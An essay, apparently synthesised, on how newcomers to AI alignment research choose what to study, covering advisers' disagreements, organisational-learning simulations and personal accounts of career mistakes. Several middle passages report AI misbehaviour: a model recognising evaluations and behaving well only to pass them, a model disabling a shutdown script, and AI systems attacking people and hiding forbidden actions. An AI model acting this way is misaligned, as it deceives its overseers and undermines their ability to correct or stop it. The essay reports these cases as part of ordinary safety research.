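Readers of the Google DeepMind post argued about this. One commenter asked people to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and consider only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter said most of the field seemed to have given up on solving alignment. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many researchers don't believe people must understand intelligence from first principles to survive. A third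 pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also helped create the dangerous technology.

Advisers also disagree about how to prepare for AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Vladimir Nesov wants people to partly develop research agendas that these systems can then continue. Shah expects AI to speed up practical alignment research about as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research, provided companies are willing to spend the computing power. He thinks nobody knows what this will look like, so it's more efficient to work on today's problems and adapt later. If a newcomer asked them both whether to start a five-year theoretical project, they would probably give opposite answers.

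### Advice goes out of date

In December 2024, Chan wrote that his 2022 post had held up relatively well but that he would no longer actively recommend it.

He gave several reasons. AI had advanced so quickly that researchers could run experiments on many questions that had been conceptual in 2022. Testing models for dangerous abilities became a major part of the field in 2023, and a person could start by pasting a prompt into a chatbot. The AI company Anthropic had become the main employer of safety researchers, and newcomers knew it wanted junior staff who could produce machine learning results quickly. Nanda and Ethan Perez had published similar advice. Chan still believed in testing ideas early, but by then the people he had been trying to persuade mostly agreed with him.

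Other recommendations have almost completely reversed. Shah recalled that two or three years before his interview, people liked the idea of adding more alignment research to models' training data so that AI could help with that research. By late 2025, researchers instead worried that a model might pick up the character of a malicious AI from this material, or learn how to evade the safeguards they were planning. Shah told the story to explain why he doesn't want companies to bind themselves to particular safety measures. It's also a reason for newcomers to check the date on any advice about what to work on.

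Nanda's team changed its strategy during 2025. It had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and now chooses problems that it thinks matter for making AGI go well and that it can study on current models. One of its main examples of this approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers ran their usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers measured how its internal activity differed between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

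This is the simple technique from Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts. Years of work on more elaborate methods hadn't produced anything better for the purpose, and a year earlier no model had been capable enough for such a study. The team therefore now advises researchers to try simple methods first, and to have a stronger justification before studying toy models or very small language models.

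One of the team's own investigations was simpler still. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, which looked like an AI resisting human control. Team members found confusion in the model's written reasoning about which instruction to prioritise. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A beginner could have done this work without knowing how to examine a network's internals.

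Shah described a related change in hiring. His team usually knew what would make Google DeepMind's models safer. The difficulty was adding it to a product that had to meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, any of which the change might violate. Over the previous year or two, he had increasingly needed people who wanted to get the obvious thing done rather than find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Advice on how to become an original researcher doesn't prepare someone especially well for that job.

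Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work, but over the past year has moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading it. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

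Those incidents also bear on the argument about difficulty. Shah said in 2025 that most known cases of models lying or scheming didn't closely resemble a competent AI pursuing an ambitious misaligned goal. The later incidents did more harm, but whether they fit that description depends on what the models were trying to do. Lindsey's team now investigates this, among other things.

Two leading teams have moved in the same direction, but this doesn't settle the question. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported that people can describe many individual neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Nick Cammarata, one of its co-authors, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared. Much of the field, including Cammarata, had concluded that networks pack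 unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, based on a few famous cases such as the neuron that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars.

Almost none of the neurons in the old image model's last layer made sense to researchers, which Cammarata now blames on ordinary flaws in the model and weak tools for studying it. In networks with better designs but the same size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons make sense. He calls this explanation a working hypothesis. If it holds up, a newcomer who gave up on full understanding in 2025 because experts thought it was out of reach will have followed advice that became outdated in about a year.

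### What AI agents change

Cammarata also urges researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", using AI agents that can do long tasks on their own. He isn't writing a guide for newcomers, but agents affect the usual advice about speed in a fairly predictable way.

Suppose each round of research takes four hours to write and run the code and one hour to interpret the result and choose the next experiment. If agents cut the four hours to 24 minutes, the round takes 1.4 hours instead of five, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. Interpreting and choosing now take about 71% of the round, up from 20%. Even if agents wrote and ran the code instantly, the round would still take an hour unless the researcher made decisions faster or gave some of them to the agents.

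This strengthens the case for testing ideas early, because each test takes less work. Chan thought newcomers avoided experiments mainly because of the tedious work, such as cleaning up data, and agents can do a lot of that. But beginners now need good judgement sooner. Someone who could run only one experiment a day had time to wonder whether it was the right one. When thirty results are waiting each morning, the hard part is noticing which matter and which come from a bug.

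Advisers haven't had long to see how people develop research taste when agents run most of the experiments. Beginners might develop it faster because they see more results, or more slowly because they no longer handle the data themselves. Guides written before 2026, including the ones newcomers read most, aren't much help on this question.

### Advisers learn from their own mistakes

Chan illustrates his 2022 advice with his own failures. In late 2016 and early 2017, he spent a month on a language model that treated sentences as tree structures, mostly fixing the code. He thinks testing the idea on a few toy tasks would have shown him much sooner that it was wrong. In another project, he wanted to use Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, to learn what people value. Respected professors had published impressive results with these networks, but he worked on the project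 for several months without success. A colleague later found that many of these methods, including the one Chan had used, often failed on a toy problem with only four dimensions.

Scott Emmons objected to Chan's advice about toy examples. Each was warning newcomers about the mistake he knew best: Chan had trusted a method without trying it on a toy problem, while Emmons had seen people trust methods because they passed toy tests.

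An adviser's history also affects what they leave out. Looking back in 2024, Chan said he would add another reason for testing ideas early, which is that most researchers need concrete results, even small ones, to stay motivated. He guessed that he had missed this because he was thinking about research projects rather than the people doing them.

Successful people can also disagree about why they succeeded. Nanda's team wants researchers to check their progress with objective tasks, and often recommends that beginners set a tentative one from the start. Lindsey told the team that he finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. His group prefers to pick an interesting question and try everything until it understands what is going on. Nanda's team considers Lindsey's group unusually good at this kind of work, but doesn't expect many readers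 to be able to copy its approach.

Psychologists have tested whether strong performers give better advice, though not for advice about research. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) ran a series of studies with 8,693 adults for *Tips From the Top*. According to Humintell's *Do the Best Performers Give the Best Advice?* (2022), about 1,000 people in the first study played the game Word Scramble. When the researchers then asked, most people thought better players would also be better at helping others play.

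Participants then played after receiving advice from earlier players, but the researchers didn't tell them how well their advisers had done. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from anyone else, but the people who received it believed it had helped more. The best players had given more advice, and the recipients apparently mistook quantity for quality. ScienceBlog's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* gives some of the researchers' explanations, including that excellent performers may not be good at explaining what they know, and that people can't act on a very long list of suggestions.

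These results don't show that senior alignment researchers give bad advice. The best players were just the best among adults who had tried a word game, and hadn't spent years learning from colleagues and correcting students. The Psychologist notes that the researchers measured only short-term benefits, and that people might have gained more from long advice with time to absorb it. But the studies show that people can do something well without knowing what would help someone else do it, and that the people they advise may not notice. Word-game players see their scores within minutes, while a newcomer who follows a long guide to alignment research may wait years for a result, and even then won't know how the opposite advice would have turned out.

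### What the field needs and what a newcomer needs

Nanda's team accepts that undirected curiosity may lead to some of the most important discoveries, and wants some researchers to follow it. But the team thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it, so it advises the typical researcher to move towards practical tasks. An adviser who thought too few did would recommend the opposite, even if that adviser wanted the same overall mix of research as the team.

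A newcomer also has to earn a living, whatever the field is short of. March studied a simple version of this problem in which organisations compete and only the best performance counts. An organisation with unpredictable results can beat one with a better average, and this becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. But unpredictable results are a disadvantage for an organisation that mainly wants to avoid coming last.

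Suppose a newcomer to research can choose a conventional project or an unusual one. In this invented example, project scores follow a bell curve. A score of 55 is enough to get another grant, and 80 is a breakthrough.

| | Conventional project | Unusual project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation (typical spread) | 5 | 15 |
| Chance of another grant | 84% | 37% |
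| Chance of a breakthrough | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Chance of at least one breakthrough if 100 people choose it | 0.3% | 90% |

Two advisers could agree on every number in the table and still give opposite advice. An adviser who cares about this newcomer's career should recommend the conventional project, while one who cares only about the field should send all hundred people to work on unusual projects.

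### March's model of a group that learns

March's best-known model concerns how quickly people should adopt the shared beliefs of their organisation. It works like this:

1. The world consists of 30 separate questions, each with a correct answer of 1 or −1.
2. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief about every question: 1, −1 or 0, which means no opinion. The organisation also has a set of official beliefs, which March calls its code, and these all start at 0.
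3. In each round, people compare their beliefs with the code. Wherever the code holds an opinion different from theirs, they adopt it with probability *p*₁.
4. The code changes too, by following the people who are right about more questions than it is. If most of these better-informed people disagree with the code on a question, it switches to their answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *k* is the number who disagree minus the number who agree.
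5. This continues until the code and all 50 people hold identical beliefs, which may be wrong.

March ran 80 simulations for each setting. Groups ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code slowly. They did best when the code also changed quickly to match the beliefs of the better-informed members.

Suppose the code is wrong about one question and ten people have the right answer. If people adopt the code's beliefs with a probability of 0.9 per round, on average only one of the ten will still be right after one round, and probably none after two. If the probability is 0.1, on average nine will still be right after one round, and three or four after ten. Now suppose seven people are better informed than the code, and five of them disagree with it on this question while two agree. Then *k* is 5 − 2 = 3, and if *p*₂ is 0.5, the code has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of switching to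 the right answer that round. When people adopt the code's beliefs slowly, the code gets many chances to improve before the disagreement disappears.

Adopting the code quickly is still good for the individual, because the code is more accurate than the average person. March found that groups mixing very fast and very slow learners ended up knowing more than groups in which everyone learned at the same average speed. Until the group fully agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners knew more. March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer to learn slowly.

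When everyone learns quickly, replacing some members each round also makes the code more accurate, even though recruits know less than the people they replace. The experienced members' knowledge is already in the code, whereas a recruit occasionally knows something that isn't. Turnover matters even more when the world changes. March ran a version in which each correct answer had a 2% chance of flipping every round. With a fixed membership, the code became more accurate for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody could correct it. Replacing about a tenth of the members each round prevented this.

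*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of March's simulation, also found that a little turnover helps when people adopt the shared view quickly. March warned that recruits contribute less if they already think like the organisation, which resembles Shimi's complaint that Refine's applicants were too similar.

If the code represents the views of senior alignment researchers, the model supports both sides of the argument about deference. Toby Shevlane tells beginners to learn quickly from senior people, which makes beginners better informed. tsvibt and John Wentworth want newcomers to keep their own views for longer, which may eventually make the whole field better informed.

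But slow learners help only if the organisation can tell which of them to learn from. March assumes it can, since the code in his model follows people who really are right more often. Alignment researchers can't rely on that assumption, because their field hasn't agreed on what counts as success. Newcomers who hold out against the consensus may be right without anyone noticing, and the field could end up following people who are confident and wrong.

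### Can researchers share too much?

In widely cited simulations published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how much scientists should tell each other about their results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with an example about doctors.

The doctors have an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but as far as they know, the new one could also work 49.9% of the time. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If all the doctors settle on the old drug, they stop collecting data on the new one, so they never learn that it works better.

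Zollman compared groups in which every doctor sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings were more likely to agree on the better drug.

Bad luck explains the difference. A doctor who gives the new drug to 1,000 patients expects 501 successes, but will see fewer than 500 about 46% of the time. If everyone sees a run of such results, they may all abandon the new drug. In a ring, only a few doctors see those results, and the others keep testing. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake by dropping a promising approach after hearing about a couple of disappointing early attempts.

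Rosenstock and her colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors each treating batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared once it worked 52.5% of the time. At 52.5%, only about 5% of batches would have fewer than 500 successes, so bad luck would rarely mislead a doctor.

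Larger groups also gained less from limiting how widely members shared results. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the connected group took an average of 20 rounds to agree, while the ring took 1,977.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited communication helps only when a problem is especially hard to learn about because there are few researchers, little data in each round and little difference between the theories. They acknowledge that a few experiments with human subjects have found some evidence of the effect, and that all the models they discuss support Zollman's broader claim that a community benefits from holding a variety of beliefs for a while. But they point out that sharing less data is an odd response to a shortage of good data. They would rather have some stubborn researchers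 who keep studying the less popular theory, or a rule that people need more evidence before they reject a theory.

Alignment may be hard enough for the effect to matter, since researchers have little data on systems more capable than people and can't easily compare rival approaches. But the field now has hundreds of researchers, and they aren't choosing between two known options. The models are too simple to show which of these considerations matters more. They give some support to tsvibt's advice to keep doubting the consensus, but much less to avoiding other people's papers. A newcomer with an unusual idea can read everything relevant and still pursue it after one bad result.

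### Which disagreements remain

Most of the disagreement about reading disappears once advisers say what kind of research they mean and when they were writing. They still disagree about whether the ideas that alignment lacks are likely to come from other disciplines, as Wentworth expects. The answer depends on whether researchers already have the right concepts, so this disagreement is more about alignment than about how to study.

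The disagreement about deference is more substantive. Shevlane's and Wentworth's advice differs partly because one is thinking of the beginner's career and the other of the field's needs, but they would still disagree about how far a beginner should trust senior people's sense of what matters. Newcomers have good reason to trust senior people if Shah is right that researchers can practise on the important problems now, because that gives senior people regular chances to correct their views. But if tsvibt is right that the field hasn't yet stated the important problems well, senior people may have spent ten years becoming experts on the wrong problems.

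The dispute about speed comes down to the same question of whether fixing the problems of current models will teach people how to align much more capable ones. Shah thinks it largely will and tsvibt thinks it largely won't, and better research habits on one side wouldn't change the other's mind. While advisers disagree about this, they can't agree on what a newcomer should do for a year.

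## What has gone wrong when newcomers applied advice that did not fit them?

Newcomers have to decide how to spend the year while their advisers disagree, and some have later written about the harm their decisions did. Very few say they regret following a particular guide. More often, they acted on a belief about what alignment researchers ought to do, which they had picked up from people they admired or worked with. A few ignored advice they now think would have suited them.

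### Too much preparation, or too little

Alex Turner began working on alignment partway through a PhD and wrote about his mistakes when he finished it in 2022. He had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, who knew a lot about many subjects. He felt obliged to catch up with them, so he studied analysis, geometry and topology. By the summer of 2021 he had decided this was a mistake, because good thinking depends less on how many facts a person knows than on how they weigh evidence and choose where to look next. He also admits that having a list of subjects comforted him, because he would have felt adrift without one.

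Turner put off harder work for similar reasons. In 2019, Daniel Filan suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner didn't know where the various difficulties belonged in it, and told himself it made more sense to read more papers and refine his views first. He now calls this a rationalisation, since nobody feels ready for the exercise. He kept proving theorems about problems he found comfortable, and thinks he should have dropped his two main topics much earlier.

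Turner also deferred to well-known people, assuming he had misread them when they wrote something confusing. He started to change this in 2022, and gives an example from psychology. He had read that dogs don't need to learn to salivate at the sight of food, which struck him as wrong. After about eight minutes of searching, he found a lecture by Ivan Pavlov about puppies that had drunk only milk for their first few months. They didn't salivate when they first saw bread or meat.

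One commenter thought Turner was being hard on himself. The commenter argued that beginners who find an expert's paper confusing have usually misunderstood it, and that the expert is more likely to be the one who is wrong only once the reader has more experience. Trying to catch up with productive researchers is also a reasonable way to learn what is already known in a field. The commenter is probably right that the beginner is usually the one who is mistaken, but Turner's search shows that a beginner can sometimes check a claim in a few minutes, without deciding whether to trust the person who made it.

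Turner doesn't regard the maths as wasted, and he lists learning a lot of it among the things he is proud of. He had felt it should be possible to prove why AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power, and he worked this out in two papers during his PhD. He doesn't say how much of what he studied went into those proofs, or how many months the studying took.

Richard Möhn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, regrets nearly the opposite. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers. From 2016 he tried to produce results and get hired. He ran experiments on interrupting AI systems as they learned, wrote software to impress a possible employer, and changed areas with each project. A single application could take him a week. Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020,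 but two funds then rejected him and he left the field after four years. By then he was studying the basics of machine learning for the third time. Two weeks after announcing he was leaving, he wrote that he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on those basics.

Their circumstances explain some of the difference. Turner had a six-year PhD to learn in, while Möhn had months of funding at a time and needed something to show the next funder. A commenter agreed with Möhn that aiming for immediate results was a mistake, but suggested that he could have first worked as a machine learning engineer at an ordinary company for a year or two, learning the basics while earning a salary. Möhn thought this made sense and couldn't remember why he had dismissed it.

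### Working on a weakness, or sticking to a strength

Jay Bailey, a software engineer, went to MATS before the release of GPT-4. He had wanted to get in, so he applied to many mentors who might accept him instead of first deciding what research he wanted to do. Once there, he wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, and the people around him seemed to encourage this. He spent a lot of time improving his maths, although he was never going to catch up with people who had maths degrees and had competed in international olympiads.

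Bailey got little done, partly because his mentor's projects weren't ready when he arrived. While he waited, he and another participant tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when it wrote out its reasoning first. It did, and the project took them a day or two. Their mentor asked them not to publish, fearing that the result would help people build more capable AI. Bailey disagreed but complied, and afterwards he was less willing to start things on his own.

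Bailey then tried mechanistic interpretability, using Neel Nanda's guides. In a two-week trial project, his partner did most of the work and suggested they finish separately. Bailey gave up a few days later and realised the research didn't suit him, but he had already accepted six months of funding to do more of it. He eventually made himself useful by taking over engineering tasks from his collaborator, Joseph Bloom.

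Bailey explains why this helped even though he thought Bloom was better at both kinds of work. Suppose that in a week Bailey can finish one research task or one engineering task, while Bloom can finish five research tasks or two engineering tasks. The project needs two engineering tasks. Bloom could do them in one week, but he would give up five research tasks. Bailey would need two weeks, but he would give up only two research tasks. The project therefore finishes three more research tasks if Bailey does the engineering. Bailey later got a job with the UK government's AI task force, where he could use his engineering skills to evaluate AI models.

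*David Matolcsi's Shortform* describes what can happen when someone sticks to a strength. Matolcsi, a mathematician who says he is very bad at coding, spent 15 months on the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose research agenda he doubted from the beginning. At first he told himself that either his colleagues would convince him the agenda was worthwhile, or he would convince them it wasn't and free several clever people to work on something else. After six months, they were repeating the same arguments. After eight, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He stayed another seven months because he thought of himself as a mathematician and knew of few other places in AI safety that needed one.

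Matolcsi blames this largely on cowardice, but deference also played a part. He spent most of his time asking two senior colleagues variations of the same three questions. Their answers sounded convincing enough that he usually couldn't reply on the spot, but he never understood them and can't reproduce them now. An ARC colleague disputes his criticism of the agenda, saying it concerns finer details rather than the basics. Matolcsi accepts that he may have misunderstood sound arguments, but thinks the job was unproductive for him either way.

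He had feared he would find nothing else, but after reading more widely for a few months he applied for jobs and got offers from both the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. He took the European job expecting it to be a sacrifice, but enjoyed enforcing regulation more than any research he had done. Telling Bailey at MATS to concentrate on what he was good at would have saved him some time, but the same advice might have kept Matolcsi at ARC even longer.

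### Impressive papers and ambitious plans

Lawrence Chan's two failed projects went wrong for different reasons. He stuck with the tree-structured language model for a month partly because he had no other ideas in machine learning. He says he would have been more willing to treat his coding troubles as evidence against the idea if he had believed that ideas were easier to find. He lost several months on Bayesian neural networks because he trusted published results, which had also convinced many people at his research centre. He still thinks newcomers are right to be wary of their own judgement when it contradicts published results, but he wants them to check those results quickly.

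Some of the newcomers Chan met in 2022 had chosen to combine ideas from several papers into one ambitious project, but mentors had assigned such projects to others. Those others were deferring to their mentors as well as to the papers, so advice to find a mentor and follow their guidance wouldn't have protected them. Chan doesn't report how the projects ended, so we don't know what harm they did.

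### Holding on to one project

In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a software developer writes that in early 2022 they expected to become a research engineer at an AI lab in about six months. They spent too much of that time reading a course on AI safety and taking notes, though they were better suited to hands-on work. Moving to another country that summer, after the war in Ukraine began, also caused problems, as did reading English too slowly to keep up with the literature.

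In 2023, the developer spent 453 hours on a single project that started at AI Safety Camp, working about ten hours a week for 10 to 12 months. A workshop at a major conference accepted the paper, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results. Later, the developer spent a few hours applying to a UK government scheme that pays for tests of AI models, and about three weeks building the test. It won a bounty, which the developer considers a better result than two much longer training programmes produced. The developer now advises starting with projects of one or two months.

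Another junior researcher was looking for ways to detect when an AI model behaves normally but for unusual internal reasons. The researcher stuck with a favourite idea for much of two years, although several respected researchers had recommended simpler methods. The researcher also built a software library so neat that experiments which didn't fit into it became unappealing. With only about two and a half years of research experience, the researcher did some purely conceptual work without collaborators or good mentorship. The researcher had expected to be unusually good at such work and still thinks that is plausible, but doubts that it was a good use of time.

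This researcher knew the common warning that researchers get too attached to their ideas. It had little effect because most of the ideas the researcher had been equally excited about before had more or less worked.

Quitting early did another newcomer very little harm. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is by someone who spent a sabbatical learning AI safety through independent projects. Several failed quickly, and the newcomer moved on after writing up the ones that still offered useful lessons. Other projects led to useful work in the same period. The sabbatical probably made quitting easier, since a failed project matters less to someone who isn't depending on the next grant.

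### Changing plans with every article

The clearest example of advice itself causing trouble is the recent graduate who told Nanda about changing plans with each new article. The graduate concluded that they had done and learned much less than if they had simply tried something.

Suppose a beginner switches every week to the path recommended in a different article, but each path takes four weeks to teach them much. After three months they have started about 13 paths and learned little from any of them, even if all 13 would have worked. Better articles wouldn't fix this, and might make it worse by being more persuasive.

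### Independent research without savings

John Wentworth's 2021 guide makes independent research sound very attractive. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year, chose his own problems, and called it an awesome job. One commenter found the details useful but worried that people who long for the imagined life of an independent researcher, as some of the commenter's "past selves" had, might take the risk without enough savings or support. The commenter advised them to decide in advance how long they would try and how much they needed to be earning by then to avoid looking for another job, and to have good reason to think they could cope emotionally if it failed. The commenter didn't say whether those past selves had lost anything by trying.

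Steven Byrnes took a slower route, starting alignment research as a hobby in March 2019 alongside a full-time job and children. At first he hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He began looking for funding around June 2020 but kept his job until he had a new source of income, so a rejected grant application delayed his plans but didn't leave him without money. He warns that this won't work for everyone, because some jobs take up all of a person's time or energy.

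Möhn's experience is close to what the commenter feared. He left a part-time job when Christiano's funding began, and had no funding about a year later. He can't have been following Wentworth's guide, which came out after he had left the field. He found another software job, so the financial damage seems to have been limited.

### When time seems short

People who expect AGI soon have a reason to hurry through their education. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate recalls estimating that AGI was 20 years away in first year, but only three years away by the final year. The graduate freed hundreds of hours for AI safety research by avoiding nearly all time-consuming courses and designing a special degree programme.

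The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a demanding course takes 150 hours and a person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Remaining career | Working hours | Share taken by the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 years | 80,000 | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 years | 6,000 | 2.5% |

The graduate now thinks this went slightly too far and regrets not taking more advanced statistics, which would have been useful at work. The other course choices still seem close to optimal. The graduate's estimate has since risen from three years to five, so taking a hard course now seems like less of a sacrifice than it did then.

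Some students drop out of university. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and doesn't plan to return to MIT. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a computer science student who has finished one year is still deciding whether to leave. The student is drawn to AI safety work but has no concrete plan, and calls their belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled". Even if they stay, they expect to put only about 15% of their full effort into the next semester.

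The Harvard graduate asks friends who are thinking of dropping out what they would do instead. A full-time job in AI safety is a good answer, while studying alone and looking for work is a weaker one, because a student can do that without leaving. By this test, Blair's current job is a good reason to be out of university, and the undecided student should probably stay for now. But it's too early to say how these decisions will turn out. If AI hasn't transformed the job market in ten years, people who left may miss the degree, even if they are happy today.

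Haste can also wear people out. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes someone who joined a summer residency fairly sure that they would change their life to work in the field, but quickly burned out and moved back towards a conventional career. Workload seemed to be only part of the reason. They already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and their colleagues and housemates talked about AI all day. The account is second-hand, from another resident. The post also cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety and other causes, including animal welfare, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents were self-selected, and the figures don't show whether burnout was more common among people who had rushed in.

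Another person worked up to 80 hours a week during four years in AI safety. When an audience member at a workshop in Paris asked what the point of interpretability research was, this person had no real answer, despite having spent months telling others they could work on it. Later, this person tried working backwards from possible disasters to what might prevent them and couldn't connect the research to any of them, a problem that working faster wouldn't have solved. This person then moved into policy.

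Newcomers who admit to publishing a false result because of haste are harder to find. *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest*, a 2026 post, warns that urgency may tempt safety researchers to accept AI-written code without reading it carefully, or to ignore a result that confuses them. Its main example is a stem-cell scientist who committed fraud, and some commenters objected that his case was about honesty, not quality. One argued that when time is scarce, the best work will often be very sloppy by normal standards, as long as people are open about its flaws. Another commenter is organising replications of AI safety studies, which might show how often hurried work goes wrong.

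### Where the mistakes came from

Most of these people don't blame advice for what happened.

| Person | Decision they regret | Where it came from, by their own account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turner | Studying maths to catch up | Admiration and insecurity |
| Turner | Putting off a full picture of the problem | Discomfort; Filan had advised the opposite |
| Möhn | Pursuing results and jobs too early | He strayed from a reading guide, and isn't sure why |
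| Bailey | Practising maths at MATS | Ambitions that people around him seemed to encourage |
| Matolcsi | Staying at ARC | Fear that nobody else would need a mathematician |
| Chan | Trusting Bayesian neural networks | Prestigious papers |
| Software developer | Spending 453 hours on one project | Not explained |
| Junior researcher | Holding on to a favourite idea | Enthusiasm; several researchers had advised otherwise |
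| Nanda's reader | Switching plans repeatedly | The advice in each new article |
| Harvard graduate | Skipping advanced statistics | A forecast of when AGI would arrive |

Only Nanda's reader clearly describes being harmed by published advice, and the harm came from reading too much of it. Bailey comes close, but he describes an atmosphere rather than an instruction. Any other link to the disagreements among advisers is an inference. For example, Turner's studying looks like an extreme form of reading before starting, and the 453-hour project looks like going deep, but neither person says that anyone recommended their approach.

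Turner and the junior researcher heard good advice and didn't take it. Möhn wrote that a reading guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, would have been just right for him. All three needed a reason to act on the advice they already had more than they needed different advice.

### What hindsight can't show

These accounts are fairly good evidence of what people did and how long it took, but much weaker evidence that the opposite choice would have worked better, because nobody could try both. If Turner had skipped the maths, he might have built his full picture of alignment in 2019. Or he might have formed a bad picture, failed to prove his theorems and later regretted neglecting the fundamentals.

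Turner recognised most of his mistakes in the last year or so of a six-year PhD. Perhaps he could have seen them earlier, but he may have needed those years of research to develop the judgement he now wishes he had used.

Möhn's explanation of the same events changed over time. In March 2020, he thought he should have studied first and looked for results later. By December, he thought that doing projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, and that programming language theory, which already interested him, might have been a better choice than machine learning. In May 2021, he added that he should have kept building relationships with researchers in that area. A newcomer would have taken the first explanation as advice to study, but might have started a project after reading the second.

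Luck makes such explanations even less reliable. Two funds rejected Möhn in 2020. If each had a 40% chance of accepting him and they decided independently, he would still have had a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of two rejections. Someone else could have worked the same way, received a grant and written a post recommending that approach. One of Möhn's readers made a similar point about business books, quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that comparing more and less successful companies largely means comparing lucky and unlucky ones. Möhn agreed that luck matters, but said that people can't just "noodle around" and expect to be lucky.

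Most people who write these accounts still work on AI safety in some form. They have had time to recover from their mistakes, and many can describe them as lessons. Bailey published his account partly to show people having a bad year that someone else had gone through one and still found a job. People who never found a job have less reason to write, so these accounts probably understate how much harm a bad choice can do.

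Those who leave don't always regret trying. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a former software developer who took a master's degree in Canada to move into AI policy, then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy. People kept saying that the developer sounded very well qualified, but none of the applications led to an interview. The developer gave up a year after finishing a government internship, and blames a shortage of jobs, a lack of policy experience and a poor plan for getting hired. The developer doesn't expect to regret the attempt, having enjoyed feeling good at something again after five years as only an adequate programmer.

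## When should a reader do the opposite of the advice?

Several of the newcomers who regretted a decision had done more of what they already found comfortable, as Alex Turner did with his list of subjects to study. People may also choose advice they find comfortable, so someone who loves studying might mostly read guides by people who recommend it. Scott Alexander (2014) made this argument about advice in general in *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?*, and suggested that readers might sometimes benefit from doing the opposite of what they are told.

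### Advice that flatters the reader

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, starts with pairs of opposite advice, where each piece is good for somebody. Some people need to hear that they are too hard on themselves, and others need to hear that they should stop making excuses. Some should follow their dreams, and others should go into petroleum engineering.

But people choose which of two opposing pieces of advice they hear. Alexander's main example is Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, whose followers argue for selfishness. People who join an Objectivist group probably become more selfish. This helps those who had been neglecting their own needs, as it helped a friend of his. But those who were already selfish encourage each other to get worse, while the people who needed the message are in some charity group, encouraging each other to give up even more. Alexander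 thinks, without offering data, that the second outcome is more common because it's easier to join a group that celebrates your tendencies than one that asks you to fight them.

He had the same worry about his own blog. He was 99% sure that the average person thinks too little about the role of biology in society, but much less sure about his average reader, who might have found the blog by searching for that subject.

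Alexander wondered whether people should automatically reverse any tempting advice, except for feedback that someone gives them personally. A person drawn to an essay about taking more risks would conclude that they probably like risk already and should be more careful. He admitted that this probably "wouldn't literally work", because a lot of advice is good for everyone. Hardly anybody needs to play more Russian roulette. He proposed a checklist instead:

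1. Are the people who need this advice and the people who need its opposite plausibly about equally numerous?
2. Did you select yourself into the audience, for example by being a fan of the blog or a member of the movement?
3. If so, the opposite advice may deserve at least as much consideration in your case.

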